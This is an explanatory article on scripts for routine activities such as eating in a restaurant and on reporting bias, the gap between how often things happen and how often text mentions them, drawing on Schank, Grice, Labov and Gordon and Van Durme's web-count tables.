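# Reporting bias and unstated steps in descriptions of routine activities

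## What are scripts and reporting bias?

In psychology and artificial intelligence, a script is the knowledge people share about how a routine activity normally goes, including its events, their order, its participants and the conditions under which it works. Most adults have scripts for eating in a restaurant, seeing a doctor and taking a bath. The activity a script describes is called its scenario. Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often something happens or is true and how often people mention it.

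Ordinary storytelling shows how scripts and reporting bias are connected. Someone who recounts a dinner out will describe the food, and perhaps the slow service, but not sitting down, because everyone who has eaten out knows that part. Millions of writers do the same, so some of the most widely held knowledge about daily life is hard to find in print. This is a problem for psychologists who ask people to describe what they do, and for engineers who want a computer to learn about the world from text.

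### The restaurant script

The term "script" comes from research on story understanding at Yale in the 1970s, where the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson wanted programs that could follow simple narratives. Their paper *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) introduced the script to account for knowledge of mundane situations, and distinguished it from the plan, which covers the general knowledge people use in novel ones. They developed both ideas in the book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977).

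In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank defines a script as a fixed causal chain of the things that normally happen in a familiar situation. The chain is causal because each action makes the next one possible, so a customer who has a menu can choose a dish, and one who has chosen can order. The standard example is the restaurant, which Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, adapted from the 1977 book roughly as follows.

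| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Props | tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Roles | customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Entry conditions | the customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1: entering | the customer comes in, looks for a table, chooses a seat, walks over, sits |
| Scene 2: ordering | the customer takes the menu, reads it, decides, signals; the waitress comes over; the customer orders; the waitress walks to the cook and passes on the order; the cook prepares the food |
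| Scene 3: eating | the cook hands over the food, the waitress brings it, the customer eats |
| Scene 4: exiting | the waitress writes the bill, walks over, hands it to the customer; the customer tips, goes to the cashier, pays, leaves |
| Results | the customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |

Most of these entries are slots that each story fills with particular people and things, and each slot has limits on what can fill it. In Bower and colleagues' example, a server has to be a living human, can be a man or a woman, and wears clothes within a certain range, which excludes a suit of armor.

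A script also describes events from one participant's point of view. The table follows the customer, and a waiter's script for the same evening would look different. Wendy Lehnert, who worked on the Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), illustrates this in *What Makes SAM Run?* by asking why the waiter gave John a check. From the customer's side the answer is "so he could pay", while from the waiter's side it is closer to "because it's his job".

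Schank's restaurant script allows for branches. A customer can order from a waiter or, in a cafeteria, simply take the food, and can pay at the till or at the table. Schank held that only eating and handing over money were defining events. Bower and colleagues treated a restaurant visit more loosely, as a fuzzy concept with many characteristic features and few defining ones, and pointed out that a person can go through the restaurant routine without eating. This looser view seems right. A script covers what normally happens, so anyone who uses one to fill a gap in a story will probably be right but may be wrong.

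Until Bower and colleagues tested it, the idea that people share such knowledge was an assumption. They asked Stanford undergraduates to list, in order, about twenty things people generally do in one of five situations. The 33 students given the restaurant made 730 mentions of actions, and only four were of actions that no other student listed. Agreement was weaker for a visit to the doctor, where 36 of 528 mentions were of actions listed by only one student, though there were also fewer lists to compare. All the students came from one university, but the overlap is still striking for a free-response task.

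Speakers rely on this overlap all the time. Schank noticed that a storyteller who has said only that John went into a restaurant can then mention "the waitress" without introducing her. In *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, Regneri, Koller and Pinkal point out that "did you bring enough money?" is a sensible reply to "I'm going shopping" only because both speakers know that shopping includes paying.

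### What is missing from a three-sentence story

Bower and colleagues illustrate the use of a script with a short story: "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lasagna. Later, he paid and left." Readers can easily say whether John ate, what he ate and whether somebody brought him a bill, though none of that is in the text. The missing material falls into four kinds, which differ enough to be treated separately.

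Steps are the most obvious things left out. Of the 24 actions in the table above, John's story includes four (he arrives, orders, pays and leaves) and omits twenty, among them eating, which was the purpose of the trip. An unstated step is an action that belongs to the activity and that the person performed, but that the description omits. If John had the lasagna boxed up and took it home, eating at the table was not an unstated step, only a reader's wrong guess. *The Space Structuring Model*, a text on how people construct meaning from language, gives a similar example in which Seana goes to a restaurant, orders chicken and leaves a large tip. The missing events appear in brackets between the sentences: she sat down, ate the chicken, paid the check and went out.

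All four bracketed additions are actions. The second kind is the background condition, a state that must hold for the activity to work. Schank and Abelson list two for the customer, hunger and money. They leave out many others, such as the restaurant being open, the kitchen having lasagna that day, and John being able to read the menu or ask someone about it. People tend to mention a condition when it fails and leave it out when it holds. In a story on UT Austin's computer science teaching page *Scripts*, John orders a steak, finds he has forgotten his wallet and has to wash dishes.

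The third kind is assured consequences, outcomes so certain that mentioning the action already conveys them. The idea comes from the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who observe in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it". People do say that they crashed the car and it was totalled, because a crash leaves the amount of damage open. When John pays for his lasagna, it follows that he has less money and the owner has more. Schank and Abelson also list his no longer being hungry as a result, but that is much less certain, so "he left still hungry" would be worth saying.

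The last kind is taken-for-granted norms, rules of conduct so widely followed that people rarely think of them or state them. John followed such norms when he wore clothes, sat on a chair, ate from his own plate and did not go into the kitchen to hurry the cook. Lehnert gives three sentences that would surprise anyone who knows restaurants: "John didn't eat," "John didn't pay the check" and "John sat on the floor." Not eating is only odd, but not paying and sitting on the floor break norms. Paying therefore counts as both a step (John hands over the money) and a norm (he has to).

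Norms are especially difficult because following one produces no event. If a diarist leaves out sitting down, a camera in the restaurant would still have recorded it, but no event corresponds to John's not eating from a stranger's plate. There are also endlessly many things nobody would do in a restaurant, and the restaurant script has no heading for them. The closest it has is the limit on who or what can fill a slot. A method could therefore recover all twenty missing steps without recovering any norms.

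John and Seana are invented, and *The Space Structuring Model* says that a story like Seana's is about as interesting as one about a man watching paint dry. Real accounts are more interesting, but they can include less of the routine. Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal (2019), in *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts*, quote a blogger who drove to Sham Shui Po, a district of Hong Kong, found one restaurant full and chose another. The blogger then lists the drinks and four dishes with their ingredients, down to the ginger and the rock salt. The passage doesn't mention a table, a waiter, a menu, ordering or a bill, whereas John's story at least has him order and pay. The blogger presumably mentioned the full restaurant because it was an obstacle.

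### Reporting bias and mention rate

Gordon and Van Durme gave this pattern its current name in 2013, in a paper about programs that collect general knowledge from large bodies of text. People who built such programs tended to assume that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to describe how the world normally is. Gordon and Van Durme used "reporting bias" for the possible discrepancy between reality and its description in text, including how often events occur, how likely particular outcomes are, and how common properties are. Their own program found mentions of people's eyes hundreds of times as often as mentions of their spleens, though nearly everyone has both. In medicine, the same term refers to the selective publication of a trial's results.

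This bias can arise even when every statement is true. Gordon and Van Durme repeat an anecdote from Douglas Lenat about Cyc, a very large hand-built store of common knowledge, which once yielded the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Its builders had entered only famous people from that period.

The term "reporting bias" has since spread beyond text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) recall the older observation that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", and apply the idea to picture captions. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium writes "at the game today!", not that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues argue that the captions used to train image-and-language models therefore contain few examples of counting, spatial relations, negation and the order of events.

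The mention rate of an event is the probability that a person mentions it, given that it happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people each write a diary entry about a meal out. All of them sat down, but only two say so. A waiter dropped a plate at three of the tables, and all three diners mention it. The mention rate is two percent for sitting down and a hundred percent for the dropped plate. Someone who had only the diaries might conclude that dropped plates are more common than customers sitting down.

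How often an event appears in text is thus the product of how often it happens and how often people mention it when it does. A reader cannot separate the two from the text alone, so a rare event and a common but dull one can appear equally often. If people mentioned every event at the same rate, the relative frequencies of events in text would match those in life. But people try to be informative and to interest their listeners, so they mention some events at higher rates than others, which distorts the frequencies in text.

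More text would help only partly. A hundred times as many diaries would contain three hundred dropped plates and two hundred people sitting down, so the proportions would be as wrong as before. The core of Kamath and colleagues' argument about captions is that the habits behind the omissions do not change as the collection grows. But two hundred mentions are plenty to establish that diners sit down at all. More text can therefore show that a rarely mentioned step happens, but it does little to show how often. It does not help with anything that is never mentioned, which may include many norms.

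Mention rates also depend on the kind of text and the occasion, not just on the event. Gordon and Van Durme expect them to differ between an encyclopedia and a novel, and even between two newspapers. Bower and colleagues first asked students to write a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, but the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures or complained about the waiting room. Students described the routine only when the instructions asked for a list of the common actions.

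### Script learners

SAM could answer questions about steps that were missing from its input. Given a story in which John orders lobster and is served quickly, it answered that John ate lobster and that the waiter brought it, neither of which is in the story. It could do this because its builders had supplied the restaurant script in advance. In 2010, Regneri and colleagues considered it infeasible to write scripts by hand on a large scale, and researchers turned to script learners, systems that build scripts from descriptions, stories or other text.

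Existing text was the obvious source of scripts. Programs that searched large collections for events that tend to occur together produced good outlines of a criminal process, but they did much less well with shopping. Regneri and colleagues explained that writers rarely spell out the events of shopping because everyone already knows them, which describes reporting bias without using the term.

Their own solution was to ask 25 people per scenario, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to list the typical events in order, with five to sixteen entries. Such a list is called an event sequence description. They collected 493 for 22 scenarios and discarded about 15 percent as unusable. The program then lined up the lists side by side, using a method that biologists use to compare DNA, so that phrases with similar meanings at similar points in the sequence ended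 up in the same row. Each row became one event, and arrows between events recorded which normally comes first. Because the method uses position as well as wording, the program could distinguish "wait in line" from "wait for my order".

The three fast-food lists that Regneri and colleagues print suggest that people leave out steps even when asked to list them. One person used all sixteen entries, with separate lines for swiping the credit card and putting it away, but stopped at collecting the drink and so left out eating. The other two lists include eating, but neither includes standing in line. Combining lists helps a great deal, since a step that one person skips is often in another's list, but steps that everybody skips stay missing.

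Lists are also very different from the prose that a story-understanding program has to process, so other groups asked crowd workers for whole stories. Wanzare and colleagues describe two such collections, for which the writers had to include the mundane parts "as if explaining to a child". They found the stories useful for training and rather unnatural, because they were so explicit. They went back to personal blogs, picked 504 texts that looked similar to at least one of 200 everyday scenarios, and had annotators mark the passages about each scenario. The annotators marked 387 sentences about eating in a restaurant but only three, all in one text, about replacing a garbage bag.

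## Why do people leave out what everyone knows?

Many bloggers change their garbage bags, but almost none write about it. There are three plausible explanations. Their readers already know how to do it, an account of it would be dull even for a reader who didn't, and the blogger may have been thinking about something else at the time and so have little to report. Philosophers of language have written about what listeners already know, narrative scholars about what makes a story worth telling, and psychologists about skills that people use without attending to them. All three explanations probably apply to most routine steps, but it still matters how much each contributes, because a question that gets people to report a step they thought too obvious to mention may not work for a step they never noticed.

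### The listener already knows

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative effort in which people expect each other to serve a common purpose. Two of his maxims for cooperative speakers concern quantity. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. In an account of a restaurant meal, "I sat down" is more information than a listener who knows restaurants needs.

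Grice was less sure about the rule against saying too much. He conceded that surplus information might merely waste time, but suggested that it could confuse hearers by raising side issues, or mislead them into thinking the speaker had a reason for including it. He also suspected that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", would have the same effect as the rule.

A well-known example from Grice shows how an obvious remark can mislead. A asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B replies that he likes his colleagues and "he hasn't been to prison yet". Because this is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, A starts to wonder whether the friend is dishonest or his colleagues are treacherous. A diner who made a point of writing "I paid the bill" would risk a milder misunderstanding of the same kind. So speakers have a reason to leave out the obvious even when saying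 it would take no effort.

Stating the obvious can also give a listener too little information. In her lecture slides *Bias in Text*, Rudinger (2017) imagines someone who answers "What are you doing?" with "Breathing, and occasionally blinking." She classes this reply as not informative enough, which seems right, since the person asking wanted to know what was different about that moment.

In information theory, a listener who learns that an event happened gains −log₂ *p* bits of information, where *p* is the probability the listener gave the event beforehand. Learning that a fair coin landed heads gives one bit. An event with a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.0145 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits, roughly 460 times as much.

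The previous section's story, in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves, omits twenty of the script's actions. If the listener gives each missing action a probability of 0.99, given the ones before it, stating all twenty would convey 20 × 0.0145, or 0.29 bits, less than a third of the information in a coin toss. If the listener puts the chance of a waiter dropping a plate at one in a hundred, mentioning that event would convey about 6.6 bits, more than twenty times as much as the whole missing routine.

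The formula uses the listener's probability, so the same step can be worth mentioning to one person and not to another. Paying before the food arrives might have a probability of 0.99 for a regular at a burger bar and 0.5 for a visitor from abroad, who would gain one bit of information from hearing about it. Speakers therefore need some idea of what their listeners expect.

Philosophers and psychologists discuss this in terms of common ground, which is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. In the simplest version in Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), a proposition is common ground when everyone in the conversation believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Speakers take common ground for granted and, in a simple exchange of information, talk to tell others things they did not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to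 Assertion* quotes an earlier remark of Stalnaker's that to assert what the parties already presuppose is "to attempt to do something that is already done". In the formula, such an assertion has *p* = 1 and gives the listener zero bits.

Common ground can also grow without anyone speaking. Stalnaker imagines two people sitting together when the lights go out. If they share the belief that clocks stop in a power cut, it becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped. The assured consequences of an action, such as owning a book after paying for it, become common ground in the same way.

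In *Using Language*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) points out that people cannot actually have an endless series of beliefs about beliefs in their heads. He argues that they rely on a shared basis, meaning evidence that is open to both of them and that both can see is open to both. The basis can be the scene in front of them, as when two people look at a shell on a beach. Strangers often rely on membership of the same community. Two people who discover that they are both American can take it for granted that people drive on the right, wear dark clothes to funerals and follow a certain routine in restaurants. Clark explicitly treats this restaurant script as common ground. With a Korean acquaintance, he would assume only that each country's restaurants have their own routine, since the details may be very different.

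People seem to be good at judging what others know. Clark reports work by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss, who showed Columbia University students pictures of fifteen public figures and asked how identifiable each would be to other students there. Of the students, 93 percent could actually name Woody Allen and 80 percent Clint Eastwood, but only 7 percent could name the financier Carl Icahn and none could name T. Boone Pickens. The correlation between the students' estimates and the actual percentages was 0.95.

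The estimates were biased towards what each student knew. About half of the students could name General Alexander Haig, and they expected him to be much more recognizable than the other half did. Since anyone who describes a routine knows it, this bias should make people leave out too much rather than too little, especially if they are experts. But recognizing celebrities is very different from knowing the steps of a routine, and a person who can estimate what others know when asked may not do so while telling a story.

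### The routine is not worth telling

Information alone cannot explain what people choose to tell. Families retell stories that everyone at the table has heard before, and the listeners enjoy them and may complain if the teller skips a part. There are also countless things that listeners don't know and would not want to hear.

The linguist William Labov, who collected accounts of personal experience in interviews, developed the idea of reportability in a 1997 essay. A story takes longer than a normal turn in a conversation, so the narrator is asking listeners to keep giving the floor back until it ends. Labov defines a reportable event as one that justifies holding the floor this way, and he holds that a story needs at least one. Without it, the narrator can expect to hear "So what?", for which Labov (2010) lists "Et puis?" and "Y que?" as equivalents. The most reportable event in a story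 is the least common one and the one that most affects the needs and desires of the people involved. Sitting down at a table is common and has little effect on anyone's needs or desires.

Labov's main example is a story that Harold Shambaugh told in Columbus, Ohio, in 1970. Shambaugh was drinking with his shipmates in a bar in Buenos Aires when a Norwegian sailor came over and complained that Shambaugh was sitting with his woman. Shambaugh shoved him and told him to go away, and the next thing he knew he was on the floor with his throat cut. Shambaugh covers the entire routine of visiting a bar in one clause, "settin' at a table drinkin'".

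Labov thinks that a narrator starts from the most reportable event, asks "How did that happen?", and asks the same about each answer until the only possible reply is that people usually do this kind of thing. Narrators need that routine as the starting point of the story, but they only have to name it, because nobody asks how sailors in port came to be drinking. Labov derives these steps from his definitions and admits that he has no direct evidence that narrators go through them.

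Shambaugh also left out that one of the shipmates had hit the Norwegian with a chair and killed him, which Labov learned when he asked further questions. A killing is rare and consequential, and Labov knew nothing about this one, so neither shared knowledge nor dullness can explain the omission. Labov still considers the story complete without the killing, since the story was about how Shambaugh came close to dying. People evidently also leave out remarkable things that fall outside the story they set out to tell, so we can't infer from an omission that the missing event was normal.

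The psychologist Jerome Bruner (1991) argued in *The Narrative Construction of Reality* that a tale is worth telling only if something in it breaches an implicit canonical script. On this view, John's uneventful lasagna is hardly a story, while the version in which he has forgotten his wallet is one. Readers need to know the script to notice the breach, but the narrator can leave it unstated. Bruner adds that readers can fill in missing particulars because each story belongs to a general type. If a boy is wooing a girl, there will be a gift, and it hardly matters whether it is flowers or perfume.

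Bruner's rule is probably too strict for casual talk. Labov mentions the proposal that people in relaxed company can tell thoroughly banal stories when no other topics compete. He stresses that what counts as reportable depends on the audience, the culture and the occasion. In his view, only death, sex and moral indignation are almost always reportable.

Harvey Sacks, the sociologist who founded conversation analysis, thought that telling too much could also hurt the speaker socially. In his lecture "On Doing 'Being Ordinary'", he argued that people work at having ordinary days and at reporting them as ordinary. Someone who came home from work and described the different greens of the grass along the freeway would strike friends as odd or pretentious. People leave out such details, even when they would be news to the listener, because ordinary people do not talk that way.

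### The speaker cannot easily reach the step

Speakers may be unable to describe some steps of practised actions, whereas the explanations so far assume that they could have mentioned the step and chose not to. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* that we can know more than we can tell. We recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how, and most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance.

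Clark describes something similar in what members of a community share. Accomplished pianists know which movements are possible and how it feels to play well, and each can assume the others know it too. Skiers know how deep and hard-packed snow feel under their skis. Clark calls some of these experiences ineffable because people who have not had them cannot fully understand them. An outsider cannot get this knowledge from a pianist's answers, however many questions they ask.

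Very little of the restaurant script is tacit in this strong sense, since anyone can say "I sat down". In a milder version of the idea, which is more useful here, people could mention a step but don't think of it because they have a broader description of what they were doing. This is the core of action identification theory, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s. Any action can be described in several ways. Someone locking a door is both putting a key in the lock and securing the house. Vallacher and Wegner proposed that people tend to use the higher-level description, which gives the purpose or effect, and move down to the details when the action becomes difficult.

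In one experiment, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues had people drink coffee from either an ordinary cup or a heavy, awkward one. Those with the awkward cup were more inclined to describe the details of what they had done, such as lifting the cup and swallowing. Those with the ordinary cup preferred descriptions that gave a purpose, such as getting some energy. If the people with ordinary cups had been keeping a diary, they would probably have written "had a coffee" without considering whether to mention lifting the cup.

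This gives a second reason why obstacles appear in stories more often than smooth routines do. Labov and Bruner hold that trouble makes an event worth telling, while Vallacher and Wegner hold that it makes people notice what they are doing. The blogger in Hong Kong who mentioned the full restaurant, but not the table or the menu, fits both accounts, so examples of this kind are not evidence for one over the other.

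### Gordon and Van Durme's five hypotheses

Gordon and Van Durme attribute reporting bias to pressure on speakers to be informative, which corresponds to shared knowledge, and to be interesting, which corresponds to tellability. They say little or nothing about automatic skill. They also offer five hypotheses meant to provoke further research.

| Hypothesis | Example | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
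| The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of what they say | people mention a man with one leg, not a man with two | shared knowledge |
| People tend to mention what they value, even if it is unsurprising | people killed in a forest fire | tellability |
| People rarely mention trivial facts, even unusual ones | a scratch on someone's left bicep | tellability |
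| The bias differs between genres | sports pages over-report sport compared with crime | no single one |
| Some basic knowledge never appears in text | people cannot walk through walls | no single one |

The forest fire is a good test case because it holds information constant. Readers don't know how many people or how many chipmunks died, yet reporters count only the people. Similarly, the scratch on the bicep would be news to almost any listener, yet people leave it out. Gordon and Van Durme's brown hair example is weaker. They observe that people mention brown hair although it is extremely common, but a common trait is still far from certain in any one person. If half the people in a town have brown hair, mentioning it gives the listener a full bit of information, which is plenty for helping them pick out a stranger.

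The claim that reporting bias varies by genre doesn't explain why it varies. Rudinger's slides link the variation to differences in what audiences know, which would make shared knowledge the explanation. Gordon and Van Durme's own example suggests readers' interests instead. Readers of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *National Enquirer* all know what a burglary is, but they buy the papers for different reasons.

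Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some basic knowledge stays out of text because it is innate, or because children learn it by handling things before they can talk. This explains how people acquire the knowledge, but not why adults, who can easily say that nobody walks through walls, don't say it. Shared knowledge seems to explain most of these omissions better. Clark lists gravity and cause and effect among the things that people take as common ground with every other human being, so any listener almost certainly knows about them already. But people may never have put some of this knowledge into words, and automatic skill is a better explanation for that part.

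People talk about instances much more often than about concepts (He, Fang and colleagues, 2022, *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*), a pattern that none of the three explanations fits well. For example, there is plenty of text about flu and colds, and much less about contagious disease in general. This is because people mostly have particular illnesses and talk about those, rather than because they leave out the general point as obvious or dull.

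### Remedies, and how to tell the explanations apart

If people skip a step because their listener knows it, they should include it for a listener who doesn't, such as a child or a foreign visitor. Crowd workers who wrote stories "as if explaining to a child" did produce very explicit ones, but their instructions also asked for the mundane parts, so the explicitness can't be attributed to the imagined child alone.

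If people leave out routine steps because they are dull, the remedy is a form of writing meant to describe the routine. Labov calls recipes pseudo-narratives because they take the form of a story but contain no event that would justify telling one. The best evidence here is that Bower and colleagues got the routine from their students when they asked for a list, but not when they asked for a boring story. The same researchers read both, so shared knowledge cannot explain the difference. However, the request for a list also made clearer what the researchers wanted.

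Neither remedy would help much with steps that speakers don't notice. Somebody has to watch for those. Gordon and Van Durme remark that nobody who says "John entered the room" adds "He blinked. He breathed." They suggest that programs could learn about such actions from video. Vallacher and Wegner's work suggests a simpler method, which is to make the action harder, as the awkward cup did, and then ask people what they did.

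Asking people directly can also get them to state the obvious. To build ATOMIC, a large collection of everyday knowledge, crowd workers read events such as "PersonX is hungry" and filled in what PersonX would want next. According to He and colleagues, this reduces reporting bias. That is plausible, since the question shows that an obvious answer is welcome. But it removes two reasons for leaving something out, that everyone knows it and that it is dull, so a good answer cannot show which reason had kept people from mentioning it. Workers can also write down only what comes to mind.

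An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the audience and the type of description. Researchers could film people packing a suitcase, then ask some to tell a friend about it and others to tell someone who has never packed one. Two more groups could write instructions, one for the friend and one for the novice. Steps that appear only for the novice were left out for the friend because the friend already knew them. Steps that appear in the instructions even for the friend were left out of the spoken account because they were dull. Steps that are on the film but in none of the four kinds of description are the best candidates for automatic skill, though some may have seemed too trivial to mention.

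Bruner and Joan Lucariello studied the monologues of a girl named Emily between the ages of 22 and 33 months. *Expectations and Experientiality* (2016) reports that her first stories included only what was regular and expected in her world. On all three explanations, she had little reason to leave out routines, because she was talking to herself, with no listener to inform or bore, and daily routines were still new to her. This is only one child, but her case suggests that people start omitting routines only after they have mastered them and have an audience.

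None of these remedies works well for norms that people take for granted. Someone explaining restaurants to a novice might not think of them, and etiquette books concentrate on rules that people do break. A camera doesn't help either, because following a norm produces no event to record. The awkward cup suggests that people may notice a norm when somebody breaks it, and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students break norms deliberately.

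## How far do word counts in text depart from how often things happen?

Gordon and Van Durme presented their five hypotheses with counts of words and phrases from two sources. One is a Google list of how often short phrases, or n-grams, occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The other is the output of KNEXT, a program that parses sentences and turns them into claims about what is possible. In an example from Gordon's thesis, *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text*, KNEXT can use a blog post about someone "ready to bolt like a frightened rabbit" to derive that a rabbit may be frightened. By 2013 KNEXT had collected 73 million distinct claims from newspapers, books, Wikipedia and blogs.

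### Murders, hugs and spleens

The counts for actions and events were as follows.

| Phrase | Occurrences in web text | Occurrences for each "hugged" | Times KNEXT learned it about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 | 19 | 372,042 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 | 6.4 | 179,395 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 4.7 | 16,890 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | 1.6 | 5,617 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 1.2 | 41,215 |
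| hugged | 610,040 | 1 | 11,453 |
| blinked | 390,692 | 0.64 | 21,973 |
| was late | 368,922 | 0.60 | 31,168 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 0.28 | 4,052 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 0.04 | 14 |

In the web text, "murdered" is 4.7 times as common as "hugged" and 3.9 times as common as "breathed", although everyone breathes thousands of times a day and very few people ever murder anyone. But the two most common words on the list, "spoke" and "laughed", describe things people do all the time. Writers have good reason to mention speaking, because what somebody said is often the point of the story.

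"Inhaled" and "exhaled" make a cleaner comparison because people breathe in and out equally often, yet "inhaled" is 5.8 times as common. This is probably because inhaling smoke, fumes or food can cause harm, whereas exhaling rarely does.

"Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Some uses of "was late" must be in sentences like "it was late", which are about the hour, not a person. KNEXT's figures cover only claims about people, and they are even more lopsided, with 31,168 for being late and 14 for being on time. But 14 is so low that KNEXT may have handled the phrase "on time" poorly.

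KNEXT also reverses the order of murder and breathing, but by accident. It discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim, and Gordon adds in his thesis that the parser regularly mistook "murdered" for a passive. A program that learns from text can therefore add its own distortions to those of the writers, and here the two happened to have opposite effects.

Gordon and Van Durme counted mentions of body parts in phrases such as "her eyes" and "my spleen". Eyes appeared 18,455,030 times and spleens 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to 1. Heads appeared more than a thousand times as often as gallbladders. These differences reflect what people choose to write about rather than what bodies contain.

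Logic can also put a limit on the real frequencies. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, but "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Nobody wins an Academy Award without being nominated, but "won the academy award" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" only 4,551 times. People might not mention losing a race because it is embarrassing, but embarrassment hardly explains the low count for Oscar nominations.

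### Frequency times mention rate

All of these cases fit a simple model, in which the expected number of mentions of an event is the number of times it happens, *f*, multiplied by its mention rate, *m*. For two events A and B:

mentions of A ÷ mentions of B = (*f*_A ÷ *f*_B) × (*m*_A ÷ *m*_B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each write an account of a restaurant visit. Customers read the menu in 99 percent of visits, and 2 percent of those who read it mention doing so. The kitchen runs out of a dish in 1 percent of visits, and 90 percent of the customers affected mention it. The accounts will contain about 9,900 × 0.02 = 198 mentions of reading the menu and 100 × 0.9 = 90 mentions of a missing dish. Reading the menu is 99 times as common as a missing dish in the visits but only 2.2 times as common in the accounts. The ratio shrinks by a factor of 45 because customers affected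 by a missing dish are 45 times as likely to mention it as customers who read the menu are to mention reading it.

Someone who had never been to a restaurant could not infer what happens there from the 198 and the 90, because very different restaurants would produce the same accounts.

| | Visits with menu reading | Mention rate | Visits with a missing dish | Mention rate | Mentions in the text |
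|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 99% | 2% | 1% | 90% | 198 and 90 |
| Equal mention rates | 22% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 198 and 90 |
| Reversed | 2.2% | 90% | 45% | 2% | 198 and 90 |

In the last row, running out of a dish is about twenty times as common as reading the menu. There are four unknown quantities and only two counts, so more accounts would not rule out any of the rows. The reader can establish only a minimum. If the accounts are truthful, customers read the menu in at least 198 of the 10,000 visits.

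Measuring how far word counts depart from real frequencies requires outside information about either how often things happen or how often each occurrence is mentioned. For eyes and spleens, we know from anatomy how many people have. Gordon and Van Durme had no such figures for hugs and murders. If there were a million hugs for every murder, the counts would imply that a murder gets about 4.7 million times as many mentions as a hug, but the million is a guess.

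### Crashes

Gordon and Van Durme had official figures for one kind of event, traffic accidents in the United States in 2006. They compared these with how often phrases such as "car crash" and "motorcycle accident" occur in the web text. The last column here gives the number of mentions per accident.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled (millions) | Crashes | Miles per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
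|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,682,671 | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 12,401 | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 6,619 | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Gordon and Van Durme point out that a motorcycle is far more likely than a plane to crash on any given mile, yet motorcycle crashes are mentioned less than half as often as plane crashes. Their comparison understates the distortion, because the number of mentions should depend on the total number of crashes, not the number per mile, and there were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash. On average, a plane crash got roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash and 18,000 times as many as a car crash.

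These are not strictly mention rates, since a probability cannot be greater than one. Thousands of people may write about the same plane crash, while most car crashes go unmentioned on the web. For counts like these, *m* must be the average number of mentions per event, and the rest of the model still works.

The two halves of the table don't cover quite the same crashes either. The official figures are for one country in one year, whereas people on the web write about crashes from any time and place, including those in films. This probably inflates mentions of plane crashes more than the other two kinds, and so distorts the ratios, because plane crashes make international news.

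The number 83 also depends on what counts as a crash, which Gordon and Van Durme define as any event in which the plane was damaged. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a project that merges aviation accident records from many countries, notes that each source has its own rule for which cases to include and that the US National Transportation Safety Board deleted minor cases from before 2001. But the conclusion would hold even with fifty times as many plane crashes, since each would still have about 146 mentions, some 360 times as many as a car crash.

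Gordon's thesis also compares the populations of cities with the number of times the phrase "lives in" precedes their names on the web. The two match poorly, especially for cities in countries where English is not the main language. New York has fewer mentions for its size than London, Toronto or Detroit, perhaps because people there say they live in Brooklyn or SoHo.

### Ambiguous phrases and different genres

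Gordon and Van Durme acknowledge that fully measuring reporting bias would require real-world frequencies for every kind of event and property of interest. Nobody has collected these frequencies for most of the things people do in a day. The paper's tables therefore show that the bias exists and can be very large, but not how large it typically is.

It is also hard to know what a phrase refers to. KNEXT took the film title *True Lies* literally and extracted the claim that lies may be true, and it extracted the claim that pigs may fly from the idiom. It extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. Some of the 126 could come from sentences that deny the claim.

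The same caution applies to an example in Romero and Razniewski's *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022), which reports 238 occurrences of cold fires in the English Wikipedia and 173 of hot ones. The paper attributes the difference to people's habit of reporting what contradicts common sense. That may be right, but *Cold Fire* is also the title of a Dean Koontz novel, and engineers run "hot fire" tests of rocket engines. Somebody would have to read the 411 passages to find out how many are about the temperature of a fire.

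A higher count seems to make a claim more trustworthy only up to a point. In a test of 480 of KNEXT's claims, judges preferred those the program had found at least twice to those it had found once, but occurrences beyond the second made almost no difference to the ratings.

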